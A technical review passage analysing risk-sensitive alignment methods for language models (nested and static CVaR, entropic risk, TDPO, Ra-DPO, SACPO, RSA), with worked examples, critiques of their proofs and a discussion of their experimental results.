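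Nested CVaR can be this cautious without giving extra weight to severe outcomes. If each of the 100 tokens has an independent 1% chance of a cost of 1, the mean total cost is 1, static CVaR at 10% is about 3 and nested CVaR is 10. Whenever the tokens' risks are independent and each token's chance of any cost is below α, nested CVaR equals the mean divided by α, so it ranks policies exactly as the mean does.

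Nested CVaR also depends on how many steps it takes for the outcome to become clear. Suppose a response causes harm of size 1 with probability 1%. If the harm depends on one token, the nested CVaR at 10% is 0.1. If it requires two unlucky tokens, each with a 10% chance, the nested CVaR is 1. The two policies cause harm equally often, and static CVaR is 0.1 for both. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, list this property, known as a lack of law invariance, among the drawbacks of nested measures. For a language model, splitting a word into two tokens instead of one can change the measured risk of the same text.

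### Changing one's mind halfway

The main argument for nested measures is time consistency, which static CVaR can violate. A measure is time-consistent if, when two plans have the same loss up to the next step and one looks better from every point that could come next, that plan also looks better now.

Suppose 90% of conversations are routine and incur no loss, and 10% reach a difficult question. The assistant can answer that question guardedly, which always incurs a loss of 3, or boldly, which incurs a loss of 10 with 20% probability and no loss otherwise. At the start, the worst 10% of conversations are exactly the difficult ones, so the static CVaR at 10% is 3 for the guarded answer and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the bold one, and the bold answer is better. Once the difficult question arrives, the CVaR at 10% of the remaining loss is 3 for the guarded answer and 10 for the bold one, so the guarded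 answer is better. Nested CVaR is 3 for the guarded answer and 10 for the bold one from the start, so it favors the guarded answer throughout.

The reversal isn't obviously a fault. A developer who trains a model once and releases it can reasonably care about the worst 10% of all its conversations, but someone deciding partway through a run whether to let an agent continue has more reason to measure the risk again at that point.

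Time consistency also makes computation easier, because an algorithm can find the best action at each state by working backwards. Under static CVaR, the best action can also depend on the cost so far. Its threshold formula counts only the total cost above η, and the right threshold for the two-token example is η = 1. A cost of 1 on the second token therefore counts in full if the first token also cost 1, but doesn't count if the first token was harmless. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the standard solution, which adds the remaining allowance, η minus the cost so far, to the state. For a fixed starting threshold, the problem becomes minimizing an ordinary average, which an algorithm can do by working backwards. A search over thresholds then finds the best one.

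This is less of an obstacle for text than for a robot whose current position doesn't record its past. A language model's state contains every earlier token, so the model can in principle compute any cost that depends on the text. If the response is scored only at the end, there is no earlier cost to track. With η fixed, static CVaR is then ordinary RLHF with the score η − max(η − r, 0)/α in place of r. The backward equations apply unchanged to that score, so a response-level CVaR objective accounts for what might follow each token as fully as the standard objective does.

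### Why entropic risk avoids the conflict

Entropic risk gives the same number whether one applies it once or at every step. For two costs, averaging in stages gives

E[exp(β(C_1 + C_2))] = E[exp(βC_1) · E[exp(βC_2) | C_1]]

Taking the logarithm of the inner average and dividing by β gives the entropic risk of what follows. The outer average combines that risk with the first cost. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) cites a proof that, among risk measures based on expected utility, only the entropic family has this consistency.

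The equality holds only when costs are undiscounted. If costs are discounted by a factor γ per step, the static measure applies a risk parameter of γβ to the second cost, while the nested measure still applies β. The two measures then give different values, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) describes them as not directly comparable. Training on whole responses usually does not discount costs.

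The value V(x) in the backward equations is itself an entropic measure:

V(x) = κ log E[exp(r(x, y)/κ)], with y sampled from π_ref

V(x) matches the definition of entropic risk with β = 1/κ. Entropic risk has the same value in static and nested form, so response-level and token-level optimisation lead to the same policy. Because β is positive, V(x) is above the reference policy's average reward and gives extra weight to its best responses. V(x) is the trained policy's average reward minus its drift penalty. It exceeds the reference average because the trained policy can make good responses more common, not because RLHF encourages risk-taking with users. This is why naming a dose was worth 1.56 rather than 0 in the drug example.

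The optimism is justified only for things the model controls. If the wrong dose in the example came from a random fault in a database the model consulted, the model couldn't avoid it, and the opening would be worth its average of 0. The backward equations for an agent must therefore take a plain average over what its tools return and use the exponential formula only over the model's own tokens. DPO's closed-form solution, which reweights whole responses by exp(r/κ), would treat a lucky tool result as something the model could choose.

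### What the theorems cover

Much of the theory on learning risk-averse behaviour measures regret, which is how far the learner's policies fall short of the best one, added up over all training episodes. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average shortfall goes to zero.

With nested CVaR, the amount of data needed for learning can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on regret that grows with √(K/α^(H+1)), where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. Its bound for learning from comparisons has the same factor. At α = 10%, each extra step multiplies the number of episodes these bounds require for a given average regret by about ten. The paper also constructs tasks with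 known rewards on which every algorithm faces almost the same growth. This growth occurs because, as the table showed, nested CVaR can depend on a run of bad luck with probability α^H, and a learner has to gather evidence about it.

Zhao and colleagues object that this method compares the learner's behaviour with a randomly chosen alternative that never improves, so the total regret of both grows in proportion to K. In their own algorithm, which handles static and nested objectives, both compared policies approach the best one. The regret bound for static objectives grows with √K, with 1/α for CVaR and with the square of the number of states. The bound for nested objectives depends on the probability of the rarest state that any policy visits. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is a thousand times larger. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable in some tasks.

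Their tests used a task with four states, three actions and six steps, and a simulated running robot. In text, every prefix is a separate state, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. A bound that grows with the square of the number of states is therefore of no practical use.

The theorems also differ from text generation in where the randomness lies. Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues assume policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, and they apply the nested measure to the environment's random reaction. When a model adds a token to a text, the environment's reaction is certain, so the nested measure has no randomness to measure. A method for text has to apply it to the choice of token instead, as Ra-DPO does with tokens drawn from the reference policy. The theorems more closely match an agent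 whose commands have uncertain results.

Ni and Lai's results for static CVaR are more encouraging. Their learner compares each new attempt with one fixed alternative, and an adversary may flip up to C of the answers. When the environment's behaviour is known, as it is for text, the main terms of the regret bound grow with √(K/α) and C/α, and there is no exponential growth with length. Moving from the mean to CVaR at 10% multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second by 10, because a wrong label can distort the outcomes that CVaR weights most heavily.

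The algorithm was tested on a two-step task with nine initial choices, 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped answers and α = 20%. Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons roughly halved the final regret, from about 5,400 to about 2,650. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can solve its planning problem exactly. Neither assumption holds for a large language model with a learned reward.

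For entropic risk, Essakine and Vernade prove that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows with exp(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. At β = −0.1 and G = 50, this factor is about 150, and doubling G raises it to about 22,000. This bound suits text somewhat better than the nested CVaR bound, because G doesn't grow with the number of tokens when the text gets a single score at the end. However, the theorems assume that the learner receives numerical rewards, not comparisons.

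In discounted tasks, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the length. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* reduces the exponential factor for learning with a simulator from exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)) to exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), which matches the known lower bound. With γ = 0.99 and |β| = 0.1, the factor drops from 485 million to 22,000. Bahrami and colleagues prove that a factor of the same form is unavoidable when the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data, a setting closer to DPO's. Their bound also worsens when the data rarely include situations the best policy would encounter.

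## Penalising risky drift at every token: risk-aware direct preference optimisation

DPO's loss has no separate term for drift. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that, as a result, a model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews drifted faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, adds a drift term for every token position. Risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO), which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, keeps TDPO's structure but replaces the average drift at each position with a risk measure.

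### Token-level DPO

TDPO starts by valuing each possible next token. Let Q(s, a) be the average reward if the model adds token a to prefix s and the reference policy writes the rest. Averaging Q over the reference policy's next tokens gives the prefix's value V(s), and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the token's advantage. At each prefix, the policy should maximise

E[A(s, a)] − κ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)), with a sampled from π

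The solution has a familiar form:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/κ) / Z(s)

TDPO's ideal policy differs slightly from DPO's, because Q is calculated as if the unimproved reference policy will finish the response. In the earlier drug example, naming a dose and referring the user to the label both average 0 under the reference policy. TDPO's ideal policy therefore still names a dose 50% of the time, whereas the RLHF optimum, which accounts for its own later choices, does so 69% of the time.

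To learn from comparisons, TDPO needs the advantages in terms of the policy. The values of intermediate prefixes cancel along a response, so its reward is V(x) plus the sum of its tokens' advantages. V(x) drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, as Z(x) does in DPO. Solving the equation for π* then gives

A(s, a) = κ log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + κ KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s))

This KL has the opposite direction to the usual drift penalty. It averages over tokens drawn from the reference policy, so it grows when the trained policy gives any of them very low probability, which helps keep responses varied.

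Let D(y) be the sum of these KL terms over the prefixes of a recorded response y, and let u be the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss. The first version of TDPO minimises

−E[log σ(u − κ(D(y_l) − D(y_w)))]

Lowering this loss reduces drift along the rejected response y_l but increases it along the chosen response y_w. The second version, TDPO2, therefore treats D(y_w) as a constant when computing gradients, so the drift term restrains the policy only at prefixes of rejected responses. TDPO2 also multiplies the drift difference by a weight ω, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5 after finding that values of 1 or more made the reward harder to raise.

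Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO2 reached an accuracy of 67.3% on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Both were trained from Pythia-2.8B. TDPO2's responses were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2 for DPO. Later comparisons are less favourable. *TGDPO* (2025) reports that TDPO performed very close to DPO on three tests of chat quality.

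### From average drift to a risk measure

Zhang and colleagues object that TDPO still averages at each step and so can't guarantee a low risk of large drift. They introduce a risk measure ρ, either CVaR or entropic risk, and define

Q(s, a) = ρ(V(s, a))

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)], with a sampled from the policy

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ρ(V(s))

Here (s, a) is the prefix with token a added, and the value of a finished response is its reward. The rest of the derivation follows TDPO. The policy maximises the average advantage minus the drift penalty, so π* has the same closed form, with the new Q. The probability that one response beats another is again the logistic function of the difference between their summed advantages.

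In the final loss, the KL at each position becomes

ρ(L), where L(z) = log [π_ref(z|s)/π(z|s)] and z is sampled from π_ref

L is positive for tokens that training has made less likely and negative for those it has made more likely. Its average is the KL that TDPO uses. The sum of ρ(L) over the positions of a response is the *sequential risk ratio*. Ra-DPO1 and Ra-DPO2 replace D(y) in the two TDPO losses with this sum. Like DPO, they need only recorded pairs.

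### A risk measure with nothing random to measure

The derivation has a gap at its first step. Zeng and colleagues state in their proof that the next prefix is certain once the model has chosen a token. The ρ in the definition of Q therefore acts on a single known number, which CVaR and the entropic certainty equivalent both return unchanged. So Q(s, a) equals V(s, a), and the "risk-aware" values are identical to TDPO's.

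Risk enters later, in the proof of the preference formula, where Zhang and colleagues replace ρ(V(s)) with ρ(Q(s, z)) for tokens z sampled from the reference policy. The corresponding step in TDPO is valid because V(s) is the average of Q(s, z). With CVaR, ρ(V(s)) and ρ(Q(s, z)) can differ widely. Once the reference policy in the drug example has started to name a dose, it has an 80% chance of scoring 2 and a 20% chance of scoring −8. The average is 0, so ρ(V(s)), the 10% CVaR of that single value, is also 0, but ρ(Q(s, z)), the 10% CVaR over the tokens, is −8.

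Defining V(s) as ρ(Q(s, z)) from the start repairs the gap. The preference formula still holds, because the cancellation along a response works for any function of the prefix. But the ideal policy is very different, because the repaired objective is pessimistic about choices that the model itself controls. With κ = 2 and CVaR at 10%, starting to name a dose has a value of −8, and the ideal policy does it only 1.8% of the time, even though it gets the dose wrong in only 0.17% of cases once it has started.

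The repair also undermines Zhang and colleagues' lemma that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if its average advantage is never negative. Suppose the old policy always scores 0 and the new one scores +10 or −1 with equal probability. The new policy's average advantage is 4.5, so it meets the condition, but its CVaR at 10% is −1, compared with 0 for the old policy.

### A sign change that switches tails

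Another problem comes a line later. After Z(s) cancels, the advantage contains −ρ(−L), which the proof rewrites as ρ(L). The two are equal when ρ is an average, but when ρ is CVaR they depend on opposite tails of the distribution.

Consider one position with three possible tokens, where "5" begins the right dose, "50" begins a tenfold overdose and "ask" begins advice to consult a pharmacist:

| Token | Reference policy | Trained policy | L |
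|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 60% | 75% | −0.22 |
| "ask" | 30% | 5% | 1.79 |
| "50" | 10% | 20% | −0.69 |

The KL is 0.6 × (−0.22) + 0.3 × 1.79 + 0.1 × (−0.69) ≈ 0.33. If ρ is CVaR at 10% for rewards, which averages the lowest values, then −ρ(−L) is 1.79, the value for "ask", the token that training suppressed most. With the same ρ, the rewritten term ρ(L) is −0.69, the value for "50", the token that training boosted most. An unchanged policy would score 0, so minimising ρ(L) would reward the model for doubling the probability of the overdose.

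The definition of ρ determines which of these the method trains on, and the paper's definitions conflict. The main text requires ρ to be concave, as CVaR for rewards is. The appendix gives the formula for costs, which averages the *highest* values. With the cost formula, ρ(L) is 1.79, the value the proof should have produced, so the sign error and the switch of definition cancel out. On this reading, the CVaR version of Ra-DPO penalises the trained policy for suppressing tokens that the reference policy would have used. The experiments' settings of 0.95 to 0.99 then correspond to CVaR at 5% down to 1%.

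The entropic version doesn't come out the same way. The appendix defines it as

(1/β) log E[exp(−βL)], with β positive

The minus sign gives the most weight to low values of L, which belong to tokens that have become more likely. At β = 5, the weakest setting in the experiments, the penalty in the example is 0.32, and the overdose, whose probability has doubled, accounts for 64% of the expectation inside the logarithm. If the proof had used the right sign for a cautious entropic measure, the formula would contain exp(βL) instead, and the penalty would be 1.55, almost entirely because of "ask". As printed, the CVaR and entropic versions penalise opposite kinds of drift.

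The proof makes a further error for entropic risk when it moves the drift weight κ outside the risk measure without also multiplying β by κ. The move is valid for CVaR, because scaling every value by κ scales CVaR by κ. With κ = 0.1, as in the experiments, correcting the entropic case changes β = 5 to 0.5 and reduces the penalty from 1.55 to 0.59.

The pseudocode doesn't specify how to calculate ρ, so the formulas alone don't settle which objective the models were trained on. The low drift in the results is evidence against the reading in which the loss rewards drift. The loss can still be useful, since a developer can adopt a penalty because it works, but the proofs don't establish that Ra-DPO optimises a nested risk measure of the reward.

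### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on IMDb to write positive film reviews, and trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic HH. They tracked drift, the sum of per-token KL terms along chosen and rejected responses, and preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the chosen response.

On IMDb, Ra-DPO1 drifted less than TDPO with similar or better accuracy. On Anthropic HH, the researchers compared Ra-DPO2 with TDPO2 at four values of ω from 0.3 to 0.9. Ra-DPO2 almost always had less drift and higher accuracy, and the reduction in drift was greatest at small ω. However, the accuracies are low. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they range from roughly 53% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers repeated the ω = 0.5 comparison with three random seeds, Ra-DPO2's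 accuracy was only comparable to TDPO2's, although it varied less and drift stayed low.

One would also expect a larger penalty to lower drift. CVaR for costs is never below the average, so at the same κ and ω the CVaR version penalises drift at least as heavily as TDPO. In the three-token example, its penalty is more than five times as large. A better test would tune ω separately for each method until their drift matched, then compare accuracy. If Ra-DPO were still more accurate, the choice of risk measure would explain the difference.

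The last experiment used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to a set of instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for such models' tendency to favour longer answers. Its margins of error here are 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 points for the unadjusted rate.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7% | 52.1% |
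| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| TDPO1 | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| TDPO2 | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 51.1% |

In the final conference version, the caption for these results names a GPT-4 preview model from November 2023 as the opponent, but the text and an appendix figure name a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model that the OpenAssistant project fine-tuned for chat. The opponent was almost certainly the Pythia model, because Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, trained on one dialogue dataset, are unlikely to have beaten GPT-4 half the time. However, the text also claims that most of the methods outperform GPT-4.

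The results against the weaker opponent are plausible but modest. The unadjusted win rates are within the margin of error of one another, with Ra-DPO2 slightly below TDPO2. Ra-DPO2 leads only after the length adjustment, which adds 3.6 points to its win rate and subtracts 6.4 from DPO's. Zhang and colleagues note that DPO tends to produce longer answers. Ra-DPO2 may therefore be the better choice for concise answers, but the comparison uses general instructions and does not measure rare failures.

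### Other ways to use token positions

Several other losses treat tokens differently from one another without measuring risk. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) describes two of them. TIS-DPO weights tokens by their estimated importance, and SparsePO learns which tokens' rewards and drift terms to include in the loss.

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise TDPO and TIS-DPO for still applying the Bradley–Terry formula to whole responses, which leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit. In principle, whole-response comparisons can identify that choice if the data include many responses that share a prefix and then diverge. But recorded pairs often diverge within a few words, so the criticism matters in practice.

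Their own method, TBPO, assumes a preference at every position t:

P(token t of y_w beats token t of y_l) = σ(S(s_w, a_w) − S(s_l, a_l))

Here s_w and s_l are the two prefixes, a_w and a_l are the tokens that follow them, and S is either Q or the advantage A under the reference policy. Because the prefixes usually differ, one may already be better than the other before the next token is added. TBPO corrects for this either with a small network that estimates the normalising constant Z(s) or with an estimate of the KL at each prefix. It then trains the policy to match the preference odds at each position.

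On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the better of two TBPO variants averaged 61.0 with Mistral 7B, compared with 59.3 for DPO and 58.4 for TDPO. With Llama 3 8B, the averages were 70.5, 66.2 and 67.9, respectively. TDPO scored lower than DPO with Mistral but higher with Llama, which fits the mixed evidence from elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues also report that TBPO's answers to 200 Anthropic HH prompts were shorter than the other methods' answers and won more length-controlled comparisons.

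TBPO's loss covers only as many positions as the shorter response has, which is a drawback for safety training. If the chosen response is a 20-token refusal and the rejected one is a 300-token harmful answer, training uses the first 20 tokens of each and ignores the remaining 280 tokens of the harmful answer. This concentrates the update on the opening, the same weakness that Qi and colleagues found in the safety training of chat models.

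### Less drift is not less harm

Zhang and colleagues use "risk" to mean the danger that a model strays from its reference policy and loses reasoning ability. They accept that the reference may itself be unsafe or wrong, and argue that a safe but incoherent answer has little value. Protecting abilities is a reasonable aim, but it can conflict with removing harmful behaviour. Take the same three tokens and add a policy that has almost stopped giving the overdose:

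| Policy | "5" | "ask" | "50" | KL | CVaR at 10% of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles the overdose | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.33 | 1.79 |
| Nearly removes the overdose | 66% | 33.9% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 4.61 |

The two trained policies have drifted about equally far from the reference policy in KL, but CVaR puts the safer one more than twice as far away as the other because it has cut the probability of one of the reference policy's tokens a hundredfold.

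Suppose the rejected response contains "50" at this position. The DPO part of the loss rewards the policy for making that token less likely, and for the safer policy this reward is 4.61κ. At ω = 0.5, TDPO2's drift term cancels about 4% of the reward, while Ra-DPO2's cancels half. Ra-DPO1, which has no ω, cancels all of it, so the policy learns to avoid the overdose only from pairs whose chosen response has a different token there. The same happens at the 1% and 5% levels in the experiments, since "50" still fills the whole tail.

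Drift terms along rejected responses can also discourage a model from recovering after a bad start. Once a harmful answer has begun, the reference policy may well continue it. A model that has learned to stop and refuse at that point has moved far from the reference, so Ra-DPO2 penalises it.

None of the experiments counts harmful responses or measures how bad the worst ones are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO "may not be fully effective" for moderating harmful content. They recommend adding risk measures to Safe RLHF or SACPO for that purpose.

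## Adding a safety limit to token-level risk: risk-aware stepwise alignment

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced SACPO, one of the two methods that Zhang and colleagues suggest combining with risk measures. SACPO replaces Safe RLHF's joint training with two separate runs of an algorithm such as DPO. The first run trains the model for helpfulness, and the second trains the resulting model for safety. Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), which appeared in December 2025, keeps the two steps and adds Ra-DPO's risk term to both.

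### Helpfulness first, then safety

Wachi and colleagues use a safety score G, which is higher for safer responses, and set a limit on its average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[G(x, y)] ≥ b

With the right multiplier λ, this becomes ordinary RLHF with R + λG as the reward. The exact solution splits into two factors (∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one"):

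π_best(y|x) ∝ [π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/κ)] · exp(λG(x, y)/κ)

The bracketed expression is the solution for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train that policy, π_help, first and then solve a second RLHF problem with G as the reward, π_help as the reference policy and κ/λ as the drift weight. The second step penalizes drift from π_help, so it doesn't erase the helpfulness training.

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, with κ = 1 and λ = 1:

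| Response | R | G | Reference policy | After helpfulness step | After safety step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 2 | −2 | 40% | 73% | 26% |
| Safe partial help | 1 | 0 | 30% | 20% | 54% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 30% | 7% | 20% |

Training in one run on R + G or training for safety first gives the same last column. Doubling λ lowers the share of harmful instructions to 5%.

Separate steps also let a developer use different data for each. Wachi and colleagues tried both DPO, which needs pairs of responses, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad.

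SACPO doesn't calculate λ, though. Wachi and colleagues set κ to 0.1 when training for helpfulness first and tried several values of κ/λ, so the limit b never enters the training loss, and a developer has to check after training whether the model meets it. Wachi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the model can violate the limit, but it contains the factor exp(2Γ/κ), where Γ combines the errors in the estimates of R, G and λ. At κ = 0.1, a Γ of only 0.5 makes this factor about 22,000.

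The SACPO experiments used Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 attack prompts. The prompt sets were separate because judges had tended to overrate the helpfulness of safe answers to attack prompts. Applying DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety beat the released Safe RLHF models on both measures. Reversing the order usually gave comparable models, with some noticeable gaps, and KTO did much worse than DPO in the safety step. In later tests by Peng and colleagues, SACPO barely improved the safety of Llama 3.2-3B.

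### Averaging the helpful and the safe model

Searching for λ during training would require repeatedly evaluating the model's text, which is slow and noisy. Wachi and colleagues avoid this with a variant called P-SACPO. They run the safety step once with a deliberately large multiplier, λ_max, then take a weighted average of the parameters of the resulting model (weight q) and π_help (weight 1 − q).

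Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, provide some mathematical support for this. They prove that the exact RLHF solutions at different drift weights are all geometric mixtures of the reference policy and any one of the trained policies. The same algebra applies to SACPO's second step:

π_help^(1−q) · π_safe^q ∝ π_help · exp(q λ_max G/κ)

A mixture with share q is therefore the exact solution for the multiplier qλ_max. In the example, an even mixture of π_help and the λ = 2 policy gives harmful instructions 26% of the time, the same rate as the policy trained with λ = 1.

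Averaging two models' parameters gives a different result from mixing their probabilities. Liu, Guo and colleagues combine the two models' scores for each next token, which approximates the mixture but doubles the time and memory needed for generation. They found that averaging parameters instead is feasible but performs worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra time and memory by training a single model to match the mixed token probabilities.

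The case for averaging parameters is mostly empirical. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages models that start from the same pre-trained model and train on different rewards. Its working hypothesis is that the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the corresponding average of the original models' scores. P-SACPO's two models meet the requirement of a shared starting point, but the hypothesis does not cover rare failures.

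Results elsewhere depend on the model. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) averaged models trained on different kinds of preference data. The average relative gain in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was 7.39% for Llama-3-8B but only 0.04% for Mistral-7B. Most of Llama's harmlessness gain came from a refusal test, where its score rose from 27 to 41; on a direct safety test, it rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports a worse outcome for a different merging method, which tries to subtract harmful behaviour from a fine-tuned model's parameters. With simple linear merging, the model stayed about as useful but became significantly more harmful.

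### The two steps with a risk measure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, object that SACPO limits only average harm. RSA defines token-level values for reward and for cost, as Ra-DPO does for reward. In the form that the proof uses, the problem at each prefix is

maximise E[A_R(s, a)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[A_C(s, a)] + κ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ζ

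A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages of token a, and ζ is the allowance at that position. The drift penalty appears in both the objective and the limit, so drifting uses up part of the allowance.

As in Ra-DPO, the general definition gives the risk measure nothing random to act on, so the limit amounts to one on average harm.

Risk enters the training loss through Ra-DPO's sequential risk ratio, D. RSA's safety step minimises

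−E[log σ(u − ωκ(D(y_l) − D(y_w)))]

where y_w is the safer response, u is DPO's difference in log-ratios and ω weights the risk term. This is the Ra-DPO2 loss with safety comparisons as the data and π_help as the reference policy.

Training for helpfulness alone can make π_help more willing to answer dangerous requests. With π_help as the reference, D then penalises the safety step for suppressing tokens that π_help would use in those answers. D does not measure the harm of a sampled response.

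### A wrong sign and two temperatures

The theorem that is meant to justify the two steps has a sign error. Solving the problem above gives

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a))/((1 + λ)κ))

Q_C is the expected cost after adding token a, so higher values should make the token less likely. In the next line of the proof, the minus sign disappears, and the theorem reads

π*(a|s) ∝ π_help(a|s) · exp(+Q_C(s, a)/κ′), with κ′ = (1 + λ)κ/λ

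If the three responses in the table were single tokens with costs of −G, this formula would raise the share of harmful instructions from 73% to 88%. The plus sign is correct in SACPO's theorem, where the score measures safety, and it may have been carried over unchanged to this formula, where the score measures cost.

The other error concerns temperature, the number that divides the scores inside the exponential. The helpfulness step solves a problem with drift weight κ, so π_help is proportional to π_ref · exp(Q_R/κ). In the proof, the factor labelled π_help is π_ref · exp(Q_R/((1 + λ)κ)), which follows the reward less strongly. The formula should run

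π*(a|s) ∝ [π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q_R(s, a)/((1 + λ)κ))] · exp(−Q_C(s, a)/κ′)

A developer would have to run the helpfulness step with drift weight (1 + λ)κ to reach this solution. In the example, that leaves harmful instructions at 33%, compared with 49% when the first step keeps κ and the second keeps κ′, even with the sign corrected.

The sign error doesn't affect the trained loss. The loss contains no cost values, only log-ratios and a label for which response won, so it trains the model towards safety as long as y_w is the safer response. Zhang and colleagues' preference formula prefers the response with the higher cost, but this reverses the meaning of "cost" a second time and cancels the first error.

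Because of the temperature error, the two steps don't solve RSA's stated problem. If we ignore the risk terms, training for helpfulness at κ and for safety at κ′ gives the exact SACPO solution for a multiplier of κ/κ′, which is still a sensible target.

The experiments also fit SACPO's formula better than RSA's. Zhang and colleagues report settings from 0.1 down to 0.01, which they label 1/κ′. The smallest setting gave the safest two-step model, so the numbers must be κ′ itself. RSA's formula makes κ′ larger than κ for every multiplier λ. If κ was 0.1, as in the SACPO set-up that Zhang and colleagues followed, RSA's formula can't produce any of these settings, whereas SACPO's κ/λ produces them with λ from 1 to 10.

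Another gap affects only the token-level version. The theorem defines Q_C by assuming that the original reference policy finishes the response, but the safety step uses π_help as its reference. Suppose a prefix leads to an answer with a cost of 10 in 10% of the reference policy's continuations and 40% of π_help's, and all other continuations have zero cost. The prefix's expected cost is then 1 under the reference policy and 4 under π_help. SACPO avoids this problem because it scores only finished responses.

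### Scores on Alpaca-7B

Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training comparisons. To save memory, they compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter and trained small matrices added to it. For evaluation, they used the same 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 attack prompts as Wachi and colleagues. Their judge was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. For the Safe RLHF baselines, they used the released models.

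They also tested RSA(P), which averages parameters as P-SACPO does. The printed formula makes q the helpful model's share, but safety generally rose with q, so q must be the safe model's share. The Elo ratings below include some of the strongest versions of each method. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca-7B | 1000 | 1000 |
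| DPO, helpfulness only | 1214 | 981 |
| Ra-DPO, helpfulness only | 1257 | 983 |
| Safe RLHF, third round | 1047 | 1243 |
| SACPO, 0.01 | 1267 | 1389 |
| RSA, 0.01 | 1182 | 1404 |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.90 | 1177 | 1430 |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.95 | 1190 | 1471 |
| RSA(P), q = 0.90 | 1321 | 1437 |

Both two-step methods beat Safe RLHF, but the risk measure has no clear benefit in the plain version. At the same setting of 0.01, RSA is 15 points ahead of SACPO on harmlessness and 85 behind on helpfulness. RSA(P) looks better. It matches P-SACPO on harmlessness at q = 0.90 and leads by 144 points on helpfulness, though P-SACPO at q = 0.95 has the highest harmlessness rating of all.

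The averaged models give some odd results, however. On the attack prompts, P-SACPO's answers were 3.7 times as long at q = 0.99 as at q = 0.95, and its harmlessness rating fell from 1471 to 1179. So small a change in the mixture shouldn't have that large an effect. Published samples from P-SACPO also run on into repeated phrases and unrelated exercises. Zhang and colleagues attribute this instability to SACPO, but a fault in merging the models, or in how they end a response, could also explain it. RSA(P) is less odd, but at q = 0.99, where it is almost entirely the safe model, its helpfulness rating is 124 points higher than that of the RSA model in the table. Either its safe component was a different model or the ratings are unreliable.

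Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA suppresses "low-probability yet high-impact" harms. Their main evidence is a set of box plots of harmlessness scores, in which RSA(P) has a high average and a narrow spread. The plots cover 83 prompts across eight kinds of harm, or about ten prompts each. A model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would have a 43% chance of giving none in 83 answers. A narrower spread on prompts chosen to provoke harm suggests more consistent behaviour on common attacks, but gives little information about rare failures.

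The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the risk measure, because RSA both adds a drift term at every token, which SACPO lacks, and applies CVaR or entropic risk to that term. Running the same two steps with TDPO2, which uses average drift, would separate the effects of these two changes.

### Recognising risk in agents' records

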